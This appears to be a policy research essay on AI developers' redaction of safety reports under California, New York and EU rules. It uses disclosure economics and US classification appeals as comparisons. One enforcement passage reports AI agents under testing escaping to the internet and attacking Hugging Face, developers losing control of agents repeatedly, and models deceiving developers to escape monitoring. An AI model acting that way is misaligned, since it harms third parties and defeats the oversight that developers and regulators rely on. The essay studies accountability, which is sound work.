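New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The rewritten version (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) copies California's redaction clause almost word for word, including the five-year retention period. New York requires slightly more in the framework, where a large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California only requires it to describe its approach.

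Penalties in New York can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and private citizens can't sue. The final act has no whistleblower protections or third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the department can write further rules. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this with California, where the responsible agency has no such broad power. New York could perhaps use its rulemaking power to set a standard for explaining redactions.

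The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and it set 2 August 2026 for the European Commission to start enforcing them. Developers of the most capable models can show they comply by following a code of practice the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies.

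Under the code, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a full model report by the time it releases a model. The report covers the developer's risk assessment, its test results and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The developer may redact this version only where national security law requires it to.

The public is entitled to much less. Developers that follow the code publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models). They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code does not require them to mark or justify each omission. The AI Act also requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive.

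The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's general whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act.

### An example: a redacted test procedure

Suppose a large developer invents a quick way to test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer reports that the risk is low, but because a rival could copy the method from a short description, it replaces the test procedure with a notice that it has removed a trade secret.

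| Who wants to know | California | New York, from 2027 | EU, for a developer following the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The result, the kind of information missing and the claimed reason | The same, alongside a more detailed framework | At most a summary, possibly with no sign that a procedure is missing |
| The regulator | Nothing more automatically; the attorney general can try to subpoena the full text | Nothing more automatically, unless the new office requires it | The full report, including the procedure |
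| A court | The full text, if the attorney general sues and obtains it | The same | The full report, if the developer challenges a fine |

In California, the attorney general would first need a reason to investigate a redaction. The developer's notice is little help, because a false claim of trade secrecy looks the same as a true one. An employee's complaint would be more useful.

If the case reached a court, the judge could ask whether the procedure was a trade secret and whether the developer needed to remove all of it. The developer might lose if, for example, it had already described the procedure at a conference. But if the procedure was secret and commercially valuable, the redaction would probably be lawful, even if nobody could assess the "low risk" finding without seeing the procedure. The judge might also seal the procedure, and the public would then learn only that the redaction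 was lawful.

The AI Office in Brussels could check whether the test was any good without going to court. That advantage helps the public only if people trust the office to read the report carefully and act on what it finds.

### The trade-secret objection

Hattingh (2025) argued in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that exceptions like California's could defeat the purpose of these laws. Hattingh was writing about drafts in four states, two weeks before SB 53 became law, but the enacted California and New York laws both kept the exception.

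Information generally qualifies as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and gains commercial value from the secrecy. This can include test methods, training data and knowledge of what doesn't work. Hattingh notes that even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability could qualify. On that reading, a company could withhold a dangerous-capability result as a trade secret without arguing that publishing it would endanger anyone.

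Companies might also claim trade secrecy for information that doesn't qualify, because nobody tests the claim unless it reaches a court. Stricter checks would address these invalid claims, but companies could still withhold genuine trade secrets that the public needs to judge a risk. Hattingh therefore proposes barring developers from using trade secrecy to redact information necessary to reasonably inform the public about catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, developers would also have to submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's case. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government contest trade secrecy claims and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

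The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, by contrast, told the Assembly committee that making developers justify redactions was less effective than not requiring them to disclose sensitive information. They also warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the confidential summaries from the state. This worry is reasonable, since a regulator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target.

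The exceptions may also help the laws survive in court. The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property. The developer xAI relied on this principle to challenge another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The state replied that the law did not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes SB 53's permission to redact as a safety valve that reduces the risk of such claims,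 though it may undercut transparency.

Hattingh infers from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* that states should limit trade-secret protection early, before companies can reasonably expect it to be absolute. In that case, the Supreme Court considered pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. It held that publishing data the agency had received under a promise of secrecy would count as a taking, but that the agency could publish data Monsanto submitted after the promise had ended. California and New York have now passed laws that don't limit trade-secret protection in this way, which may make it harder to add a limit later.

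The developers' arguments justify keeping some methods from rivals, but they don't justify making a company the only judge of its own redactions, because an official can inspect a test procedure in confidence. The European code already works this way, but it gives the public little notice of what is missing. California's rule could remedy that.

### Could federal law override the state laws?

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). By April 2026 he had also published a policy framework calling for federal law to override state AI laws, including those that regulate AI development. DWT considered the California and New York laws possible prime targets.

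An executive order alone can't repeal a state law; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. California officials were still applying SB 53 in September 2026. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework in October, which Trump had laid out. A voluntary scheme would leave the state laws in force, but Congress could use it as a model for a federal law that replaces them.

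### Complaints and enforcement so far

An early public allegation under SB 53 was about a broken safety promise rather than a redaction. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI had classified the model as high risk but did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

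OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the point in the model's safety report, which said that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law, but did not announce an investigation. Outsiders could make a specific accusation because the framework was published, though its loose wording helped OpenAI to dispute it.

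A more serious case began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is injured, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Late in the legislative process, legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

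In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena on the company in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

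California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

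The complaint is an early sign that even a state investigator with a subpoena may struggle to see what a developer has redacted. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The office was still reading redacted documents four months after the attack.

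## Why would anyone believe a rule about secrets?

A state can fine a developer for an improper redaction, and readers can stop trusting the developer, but only if someone notices that the redaction was improper. That is hard even for investigators with subpoenas, which readers of a risk report don't have. To decide whether to believe that the developer follows its withholding rule, readers have to consider what it would gain by breaking the rule and what they can infer from the gaps in the report. Economists studied both problems long before AI, using examples such as house sales, flood defences and boxes of apples.

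### How to make a promise believable

The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If the buyer just names $16,000 as a limit, the seller has little reason to believe it. The buyer can make the limit credible by first making an enforceable bet with a third party, under which they forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them.

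The bet's weakness is that the seller could pay the third party to cancel it. A developer's voluntary policy is weaker still, because the developer can rewrite it without asking anyone. Where a law such as California's SB 53 makes the developer publish changes to the policy, readers can at least see when it is amended, though usually not when it is breached.

Schelling also observes that textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. SB 53 offers large developers a similar privilege, since the state can enforce a redaction rule that a developer puts in its framework.

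When no court can enforce a promise, a company can stake its reputation on keeping it. Schelling argues that this works only if other people know both what the company promised and what it did. Publishing a withholding rule makes the promise known, but the redactions still hide whether the company cut only what the rule allows.

Loose wording makes the problem worse. In 1950 the agency running the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, said it would give more money to countries with especially sound policies and less to those without. But it had not set the base amounts, which would take judgement, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had received a bonus or a penalty. That made the plan hard to believe. A balancing test for redactions has the same defect, because readers have no baseline report to compare with the published one.

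One remedy is to promise something people can observe, even if it isn't quite what they care about. An employer who can't measure a salesman's effort pays a commission on sales. Meta and Anthropic have done something similar by publishing lists of what their reports must contain, though a developer could include every item and still hide something that isn't on the list.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

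A rule that is best to announce may not be best to keep, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never build levees there, and people who believed this would live elsewhere. But once houses exist there, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build the houses and the government builds the levees.

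Kydland and Prescott assume that the government in this example shares society's goals and understands the effects of its actions. Even if it makes its promise honestly, the promise fails because everyone knows it will do whatever seems best when the time comes.

A developer faces a similar sequence. Before testing a model, it benefits from promising to publish every result except details that would help an attacker, because outsiders will then trust its reassuring results more. If a test goes badly, the developer already has that trust, and publishing could delay a launch or prompt an investigation. The developer is then tempted to call the whole result too dangerous to publish. Even a developer that cares only about the public might do so if it honestly judged that publishing this finding would do more harm than good. Readers who expect such exceptions will discount the promise from the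 start.

In Kydland and Prescott's main example, a government can reduce unemployment only by causing more inflation than people expect. If it chooses afresh each year, people come to expect the extra inflation, and the country ends up with higher inflation and the same unemployment. A developer that decides each redaction afresh could likewise keep its secrets without gaining people's trust.

### When does it pay to keep the rule?

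Let g be what a developer gains from one wrongful redaction, p the chance that someone exposes it, and L what the developer then loses. A developer that cares only about its own gains and losses will keep the rule if

pL ≥ g

The loss must be at least 20 times the gain if p is 0.05, but only twice the gain if p is 0.5. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) starts from a similar premise, that even firms with a legal duty to disclose weigh the cost of complying against the penalties they would face if caught.

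Fines alone are unlikely to satisfy this condition. At p = 0.05, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would deter only gains of up to $50,000. A company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day. Most of L would have to come from lawsuits, lost customers and lost trust. Schelling thought many agreements hold only because each side values future dealings more than the gain from cheating once. His reasoning is somewhat reassuring about a developer that expects to publish reports for many years, but less so about one that badly needs its next launch to succeed.

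Secrecy lowers p, but a developer can raise it by letting more people read the full text. Suppose each reader has an independent 1% chance of recognising and exposing a wrongful redaction. With ten readers, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. Anthropic promises its unredacted report to at least 200 employees, which would raise the chance to about 87% (1 − 0.99^200). The true figure is probably lower, because colleagues share loyalties and assumptions, and one employee's silence makes another's more likely. Still, the number of readers probably affects the rule's credibility more than a modest increase in the fine would.

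### What can readers infer from silence?

Readers can put pressure on a developer by assuming the worst about anything it leaves out, even if they never catch it breaking its rule.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains this with the example of a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may be vague but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples later at no cost. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

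The same reasoning applies to a safety test scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every score equally likely. If readers assumed that an unpublished score was average, or 0.5, every developer with a higher score would publish. The remaining scores would average 0.25, so developers with scores above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish.

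In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. He stated explicitly that the buyer must be able to detect when the salesman is withholding something. This is a good argument for marking every redaction, because a deep secret, which readers don't know exists, can't make them suspicious the way a visible gap can, and so puts no pressure on the developer.

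### A legitimate excuse changes the result

In practice, firms keep plenty of information to themselves. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would change a firm's share price but not its future earnings. He argued that they can do so because investors can't be sure they have anything to disclose. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, a later article, says that sellers with sufficiently bad information can "pool" with sellers who have none.

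A withholding rule provides the same kind of cover. Developers sometimes stay silent because the rule forbids publication and sometimes because they prefer not to publish, and readers can't tell which.

Dye's model shows how much a developer can hide in this way. Let x be the safety score, again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability q the rule forbids publication, whatever the score. Otherwise the developer can choose whether to publish, and it wants readers to think the score is as high as possible.

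A free developer publishes if its score is higher than the score readers would assume from silence. Call this cut-off t. Genuine silences make up a share q of all results and have an average score of 1/2. Strategic silences make up a share (1 − q)t. Their scores are spread evenly between 0 and t, so they average t/2. A sensible reader who sees only silence will therefore estimate the score as

[q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2] ÷ [q + (1 − q)t]

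A developer whose score is exactly t gains nothing by either publishing or staying silent, so this estimate must equal t. Setting the two equal gives (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √q / (1 + √q)

Suppose the rule truly forbids publication a quarter of the time, so q = 0.25. The cut-off is then 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. Developers who are free to publish hold the other three quarters of the results and hide the worst third of them, which is 25% of all results. The rule forbids publishing another 25%, so half of all withheld results are withheld strategically.

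Now suppose a narrower rule forbids publication only 4% of the time. The cut-off falls to 0.2/1.2, or 1/6, and developers hide 16% of all results by choice. Genuine silences are now so rare that 80% of all silences are strategic.

| Results the rule truly forbids publishing (q) | Score below which a free developer stays silent (t) | Results hidden by choice | All silences | Share of silences that are strategic |
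|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 16% | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 16% | 80% | 20% |

If the rule truly applies to a share q of results, developers can keep a total share of √q secret. Even a small exception therefore lets them withhold many results it doesn't apply to. For example, a rule that truly applies to one result in a hundred lets developers keep one in ten secret.

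### Narrower grounds and a trusted checker

Narrowing the grounds for withholding makes developers stay silent less often and leaves them hiding only their worst results. It doesn't always reduce the number of results they hide by choice, which is highest when q is 25% and falls under broader rules because developers have fewer results left to choose about. A low count of abuses may therefore mean only that the rule lets developers withhold almost everything.

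Open-ended grounds, like Anthropic's, give more cover because readers have to allow for reasons they haven't thought of. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a tighter proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for what a developer may remove from outside evaluators' findings. The developer could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. That last condition bans strategic silence, but it would be hard to enforce because an unfavourable finding is often commercially sensitive too.

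No rule can reduce q to zero without doing harm, because some test materials have to stay private. For these, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends publishing overall results and giving affected organisations and authorised reviewers controlled access to the details.

Narrow grounds for withholding also hurt honest developers. When q is 4%, readers assume that an unpublished score is about 0.17, although genuinely forbidden results average 0.5. So a developer with a good reason for not publishing has a strong interest in proving it.

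A trusted checker could provide the proof without revealing the score. If the checker told readers which silences were genuine, readers would estimate those scores at 0.5 and treat every other silence as the worst case. Developers that were free to publish would again be like Grossman's apple seller. Partial checking also helps. If q is 25% and the checker examines a random half of all silences, the cut-off falls from 0.33 to about 0.23, and the share of results that developers hide by choice falls from 25% to 17%. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found the same pattern in a model of share sales, where firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether a firm has received information.

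*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes something similar for a leading machine-learning conference. A confidential panel would verify that evidence researchers want to keep under controlled access is too sensitive to publish. Researchers could mention claims based on evidence in the most restricted tier as context, but could not use them to show that a model was below a danger threshold. This second rule is useful even without the panel, because it stops researchers from getting credit for a reassuring result that nobody can examine.

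Checking and penalties matter most when a rule seems to be working. If every developer obeyed the rule, readers would rightly treat silence as innocent and estimate the hidden score at 0.5. A developer with a score of 0 could then gain 0.5 by breaking the rule, compared with 0.33 when q is 25% and readers are already suspicious. If the chance of exposure were 5%, the compliance condition implies that deterring this developer would require a loss of 10, which is ten times the value of raising readers' estimate from the worst possible score to the best. A good record therefore gives readers reason to trust a developer, but also lets the developer gain more from a single lie.

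### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that readers know q, which they rarely do. Suppose they believe the rule forbids publication 25% of the time when the true figure is 4%. They estimate an unpublished score at 0.33, so developers who are free to publish hide every score below that. They hide 32% of all results, twice as many as if readers knew the true figure, and the average unpublished score is only about 0.20. A developer therefore benefits from making its legitimate reasons for secrecy seem more common than they are. Readers with a long record could notice that developers stayed silent 36% of the time, rather than the expected 50%. But a developer publishes only a few risk reports each year, so readers can't learn much from them.

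The example also assumes that a genuine reason for silence is equally likely whatever the score. For dangerous capabilities this is plainly false, since a finding that a model can help make a weapon is more likely to need secrecy than a finding that it can't. Suppose the scores behind genuine silences average 0.2 instead of 0.5, with q still at 25% and the other scores still evenly spread. The cut-off then falls from 0.33 to about 0.16. Bad results are harder to hide among the genuine silences because readers already expect those to have low scores.

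Published results must also be true. Laws against false statements, such as the one in SB 53, help, but a developer can still report a real score from a weak test. It can also avoid a test because it fears the result. It then has nothing to disclose, as in Dye's original model, and is technically honest when it stays silent. A promise to run specified tests with a specified amount of effort would address both problems better than any rule about redaction.

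Finally, readers must be sceptical. If they took every silence at face value and assumed an average score of 0.5, free developers would hide every result below 0.5. At q = 25%, that would be 37.5% of all results. Narrowing the grounds to q = 4% would raise the share to 48%, because developers would be free to choose in more cases and silence would not count against them. Narrow grounds are therefore much more useful when regulators, journalists or researchers treat an unexplained gap as a bad sign.

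### When publishing a danger helps a rival

In the models so far, the act of publishing does not itself harm the developer. If it did as much harm as lowering the score by 0.1, a developer with no excuse for silence would still hide every score below 0.2. Publishing a score of 0.2 would leave the developer no better off than staying silent, because readers would assume an average score of 0.1 from silence.

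For AI developers, one such drawback is that a warning can reveal how far their research has progressed. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses disclosure theory to model a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, for instance by patching software. But in the model, dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research.

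The laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they more often stay silent about dangerous findings. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Public warnings would be least likely from the laboratories whose findings matter most. Those laboratories could use a rule that allows redaction for trade secrets as an excuse for their silence.

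Paying laboratories to report can increase the risk of an accident if the payment is too large. When Ding increases the reward, the shares that publish rise to 33% and 50%, but the rival now speeds up after every warning, so the risk ends up higher than if nobody could issue warnings. Without any outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because the laboratory is itself exposed to the accident. It warns only if the protection is worth more to it than the danger from a faster rival.

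Adding a confidential channel to defenders works better. With the smaller reward, the share of advanced laboratories that report, publicly or privately, rises from 18% to 31%. The rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the theory, not to estimate how real companies behave. The result also depends on the channel not leaking to the rival.

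Ding recommends requiring developers to keep confidential logs of evaluations. An oversight body or outside evaluator would hold these logs and compare them with the warnings that developers choose to publish. The comparison would show which findings a developer had left out, including any it had never mentioned publicly. If the overseer also recorded how often secrecy was justified, it could publish that figure without revealing any finding, giving readers an estimate of q.

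## What does state classification show about secrecy rules with a right of appeal?

Since 1995, people who think the US government is wrongly keeping a document secret have been able to appeal to a panel outside the agency that refused to release it. The government also publishes the grounds on which officials may classify information. AI developers publish grounds for redaction but give readers no comparable right of appeal, so the American record is evidence of what such a right might add.

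President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the grounds for classification. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, still treated it as the governing order in August 2026, as its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) shows. Officials began talks on updating the system in 2022, but these had led to no new policies by the end of fiscal year 2024, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

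### How the order limits secrecy

Only the president, the vice president and officials with delegated authority may classify something for the first time. Agencies reported 1,661 such officials in fiscal year 2024, down from 4,007 in ISOO's *Report to the President 2004*. Other people with security clearances can generally only carry an existing classification over into new documents, which is called derivative classification.

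The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, and weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. The official must also conclude that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The expected damage sets the level of secrecy: "Confidential" for damage, "Secret" for serious damage and "Top Secret" for exceptionally grave damage. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify must leave the information unclassified.

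The order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. This ban is hard to enforce, because an official who wants to hide a blunder can often point to a genuine military detail in the same document. But the ban gives employees and appeal bodies a clear reason to object.

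Every classification has a time limit. The official sets a date or event for declassification, normally within ten years and, for most information, no more than 25 years away. Historically valuable records lose their classification automatically at 25 years unless the agency has an approved exemption, which can extend secrecy to 50 or 75 years and occasionally longer. ISOO publishes a list of the agencies with exemptions, last updated in August 2026. When Obama signed the order, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigned against excessive secrecy, wrote that one of the order's outstanding features was the principle that no information may stay classified indefinitely.

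The eight categories are too broad for daily use, so agencies write classification guides that list specific items of information and state how secret each one is, for how long and why. More than two thousand guides were in use when Obama signed the order, and FAS called them the system's "detailed operating instructions". The published order therefore contains only the most general part of the rules. ISOO examined nine guides in fiscal year 2024 and found fault with eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide.

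Under the order, employees are expected to challenge a classification if they believe in good faith that it is wrong, and retaliation against them is forbidden. They too can appeal to the outside panel, though few do. In fiscal year 2024 the panel received one such case, from someone at the National Security Agency (NSA). The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions of the text were secret. This kind of ruling is useful for redactions, where disputes are often about how much of a passage had to be removed.

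### From refusal to appeal

Members of the public start by asking an agency for a mandatory declassification review of a particular document, which they must describe well enough for the agency to find. If the agency refuses, they can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Under the procedure that ISOO (2026) set out in August, they can go to the panel early if the agency gives no initial decision within a year or doesn't answer an internal appeal within 180 days.

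One set of papers in the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library, on US involvement in Laos in 1961, went through this appeal process. The government had classified the papers in full. The appeal reached the panel in 2014, judging by its case number, 2014-030. The panel decided the case and released every page in fiscal year 2024, about ten years after the appeal reached it and more than 60 years after the events.

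The panel is outside the agency that refused, but it is part of the executive branch. Its members come from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) can add a temporary member who votes when the panel considers CIA information. The panel decides by majority, and only the president can overturn its decisions. Its independence has varied. In 2003, the Bush administration gave the intelligence agencies a veto over the panel's decisions, and Obama's order removed that veto.

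When the panel releases information, it posts the document for everyone, and agencies must change their classification guides to match, so one person's appeal can correct the rule that officials apply to other documents. A requester can instead sue under the Freedom of Information Act and ask a judge to decide whether the agency classified the document properly under the order. Judges usually defer to agencies on national security, but the published order at least gives them a standard to apply.

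The right of appeal works poorly for deep secrets, because people can't describe a document whose existence they don't suspect. Even a good guess may not help, because the order lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that it has records on a subject if their existence is itself classified. In 2026 the panel upheld two such answers from the CIA, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*. The requesters had used every step of the procedure and still didn't know whether the records existed.

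### How often does the panel release documents?

The panel has usually released at least part of what an agency withheld. The table draws on *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) by the National Security Archive, a private research group that files many requests, and on ISCAP's *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué For 2002* (2003). The later figures come from a 2019 ISCAP presentation and ISOO's report for 2024.

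| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Refusal upheld | Share with something released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to fiscal year 2015 | Over 2,400 | 694 | Over 1,100 | About 600 | About 75% |
| 2002 only | 101 | 11 | 56 | 34 | 66% |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 | 77% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 | 53% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 79% |

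Counting documents rather than pages can overstate how much the panel releases. The 20 documents it released in full in fiscal year 2024 contained 140 of the 436 pages it reviewed.

The bigger problem is delay. The panel had 221 appeals waiting in fiscal year 2010 and 1,286 in 2019. In fiscal year 2024 it received 34 appeals, decided 14 and closed another 44 because they were ineligible or the requester had withdrawn them. About 1,200 remained. If those numbers stayed the same, the queue would shrink by 24 cases a year and take about 50 years to clear. Agencies reported the equivalent of 23 full-time employees working on the panel's cases, compared with 539 on freedom-of-information requests.

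In August 2026 ISOO reported that more than half of the appeals in the queue were there because an agency had missed a deadline to decide the case. Under the new procedure the panel can send these cases back, which gives the agency another year for an initial decision or 180 days for an internal appeal. ISOO staff will track whether agencies meet the new deadlines. But an agency that missed the first deadline may miss the second too, since missing it still doesn't release the document.

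### Why appeals are not a random sample

These figures cover only appealed documents that the panel has decided, so they don't show that agencies wrongly classify three quarters of all their secrets. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that a core group of researchers and historians filed most of the appeals. They have good reason to choose appeals they expect to win. The panel also doesn't take cases in the order they arrive, according to LLRX, which adds a second selection effect.

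Suppose agencies have 10,000 classified documents and 1,000 of them should be public. Researchers appeal 60 of those 1,000, and 20 of the other 9,000. A panel that made no mistakes would release 60 of the 80 appealed documents, or 75%, although agencies had wrongly classified only 10% of the total.

The release of an old document doesn't show that the original decision to withhold it was wrong. A paper about Laos could have been dangerous in 1961 and harmless in 2024. Releases on appeal can also understate improper secrecy, because an agency's most improper secrets may be ones that nobody outside knows to request.

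When officials from several departments review an agency's refusal, they often find that the agency withheld too much by the standard of the day. These officials handle secrets themselves, so they have little reason to be reckless with them. People who didn't create a secret and wouldn't be embarrassed by it seem to judge it differently, even when they work for the same government.

### Nuclear information is secret from the start

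Under the order, information is public unless an official decides to classify it. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "restricted data" are secret from the moment they exist until the government declassifies them. The Act defines restricted data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy. No official has to identify any damage from disclosure, and the order's time limits and appeals panel do not apply.

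The definition is broad enough to cover ideas that private citizens work out for themselves. In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from interviews and public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

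The Department of Energy does publish a list of its declassification decisions going back to 1946. Each entry briefly states something that people may now discuss. One from 1979 confirms that radiation from a fission explosion can compress and ignite separate fusion fuel, and adds that any elaboration is still classified. The department also accepts proposals from the public for further declassification.

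Restricted data thus has the stricter default but, for some topics, the clearer published boundary. A physicist can look up whether a particular fact is on the list, but a citizen who reads that "intelligence methods" are a ground for secrecy learns little about any particular method. AI developers face the same choice of default. Anthropic leans towards publishing, as the order does in cases of significant doubt, while the Frontier Model Forum's advice on biological tests is closer to the nuclear rule. If developers follow that advice, a running list of the kinds of results they have cleared for publication would make the default easier to work under.

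### When the criteria are secret too

Publishing a general secrecy rule doesn't help much if officials make the real decisions under secret guidance. Agencies classify some of their classification guides. In 2013 the Guardian published a Top Secret guide leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. It covered Bullrun, the NSA's programme for defeating encryption, and listed which facts about it staff had to protect and at what level. The published executive order allows officials to classify cryptology, but only the guide showed that the NSA treated its work against widely used commercial encryption as secret.

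Secret criteria can restrict inventors who never sought access to secrets. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office must withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security. More than 5,000 secrecy orders were in force in 2010. Patent examiners used a list of sensitive technologies to select applications for the agencies to inspect. A 1971 version, released decades later under a freedom-of-information request, included solar cells that were more than 20% efficient. An inventor at the time could not have known about that threshold. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but it is hard for them to argue that an invention doesn't belong on the list when they can't read it.

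Something similar may be happening with AI tests. *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (Mullick, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that created classified benchmarks for advanced models. Governments have good reasons to keep the questions in a weapons test secret. It is harder to justify keeping secret the score at which officials would treat a model as dangerous, or what they would do next. A government could publish that score and the planned response while keeping the questions classified.

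Officials have also hidden the fact that they were withholding records. Beginning in the late 1990s, intelligence agencies and the Air Force removed more than 25,000 records from the open shelves of the National Archives, some under secret agreements with the Archives. A historian noticed that papers he had already copied were missing. ISOO audited a sample in 2006 and found that about a quarter of the withdrawn records clearly did not qualify for classification. The Archives now publishes a quarterly count of records that agencies formally withdraw, and its *Report of Records Withdrawn From Public Access* lists none for the last three months of 2024. A developer could publish a similar count of passages it removes from a report after publication.

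### Do public rules prevent overclassification?

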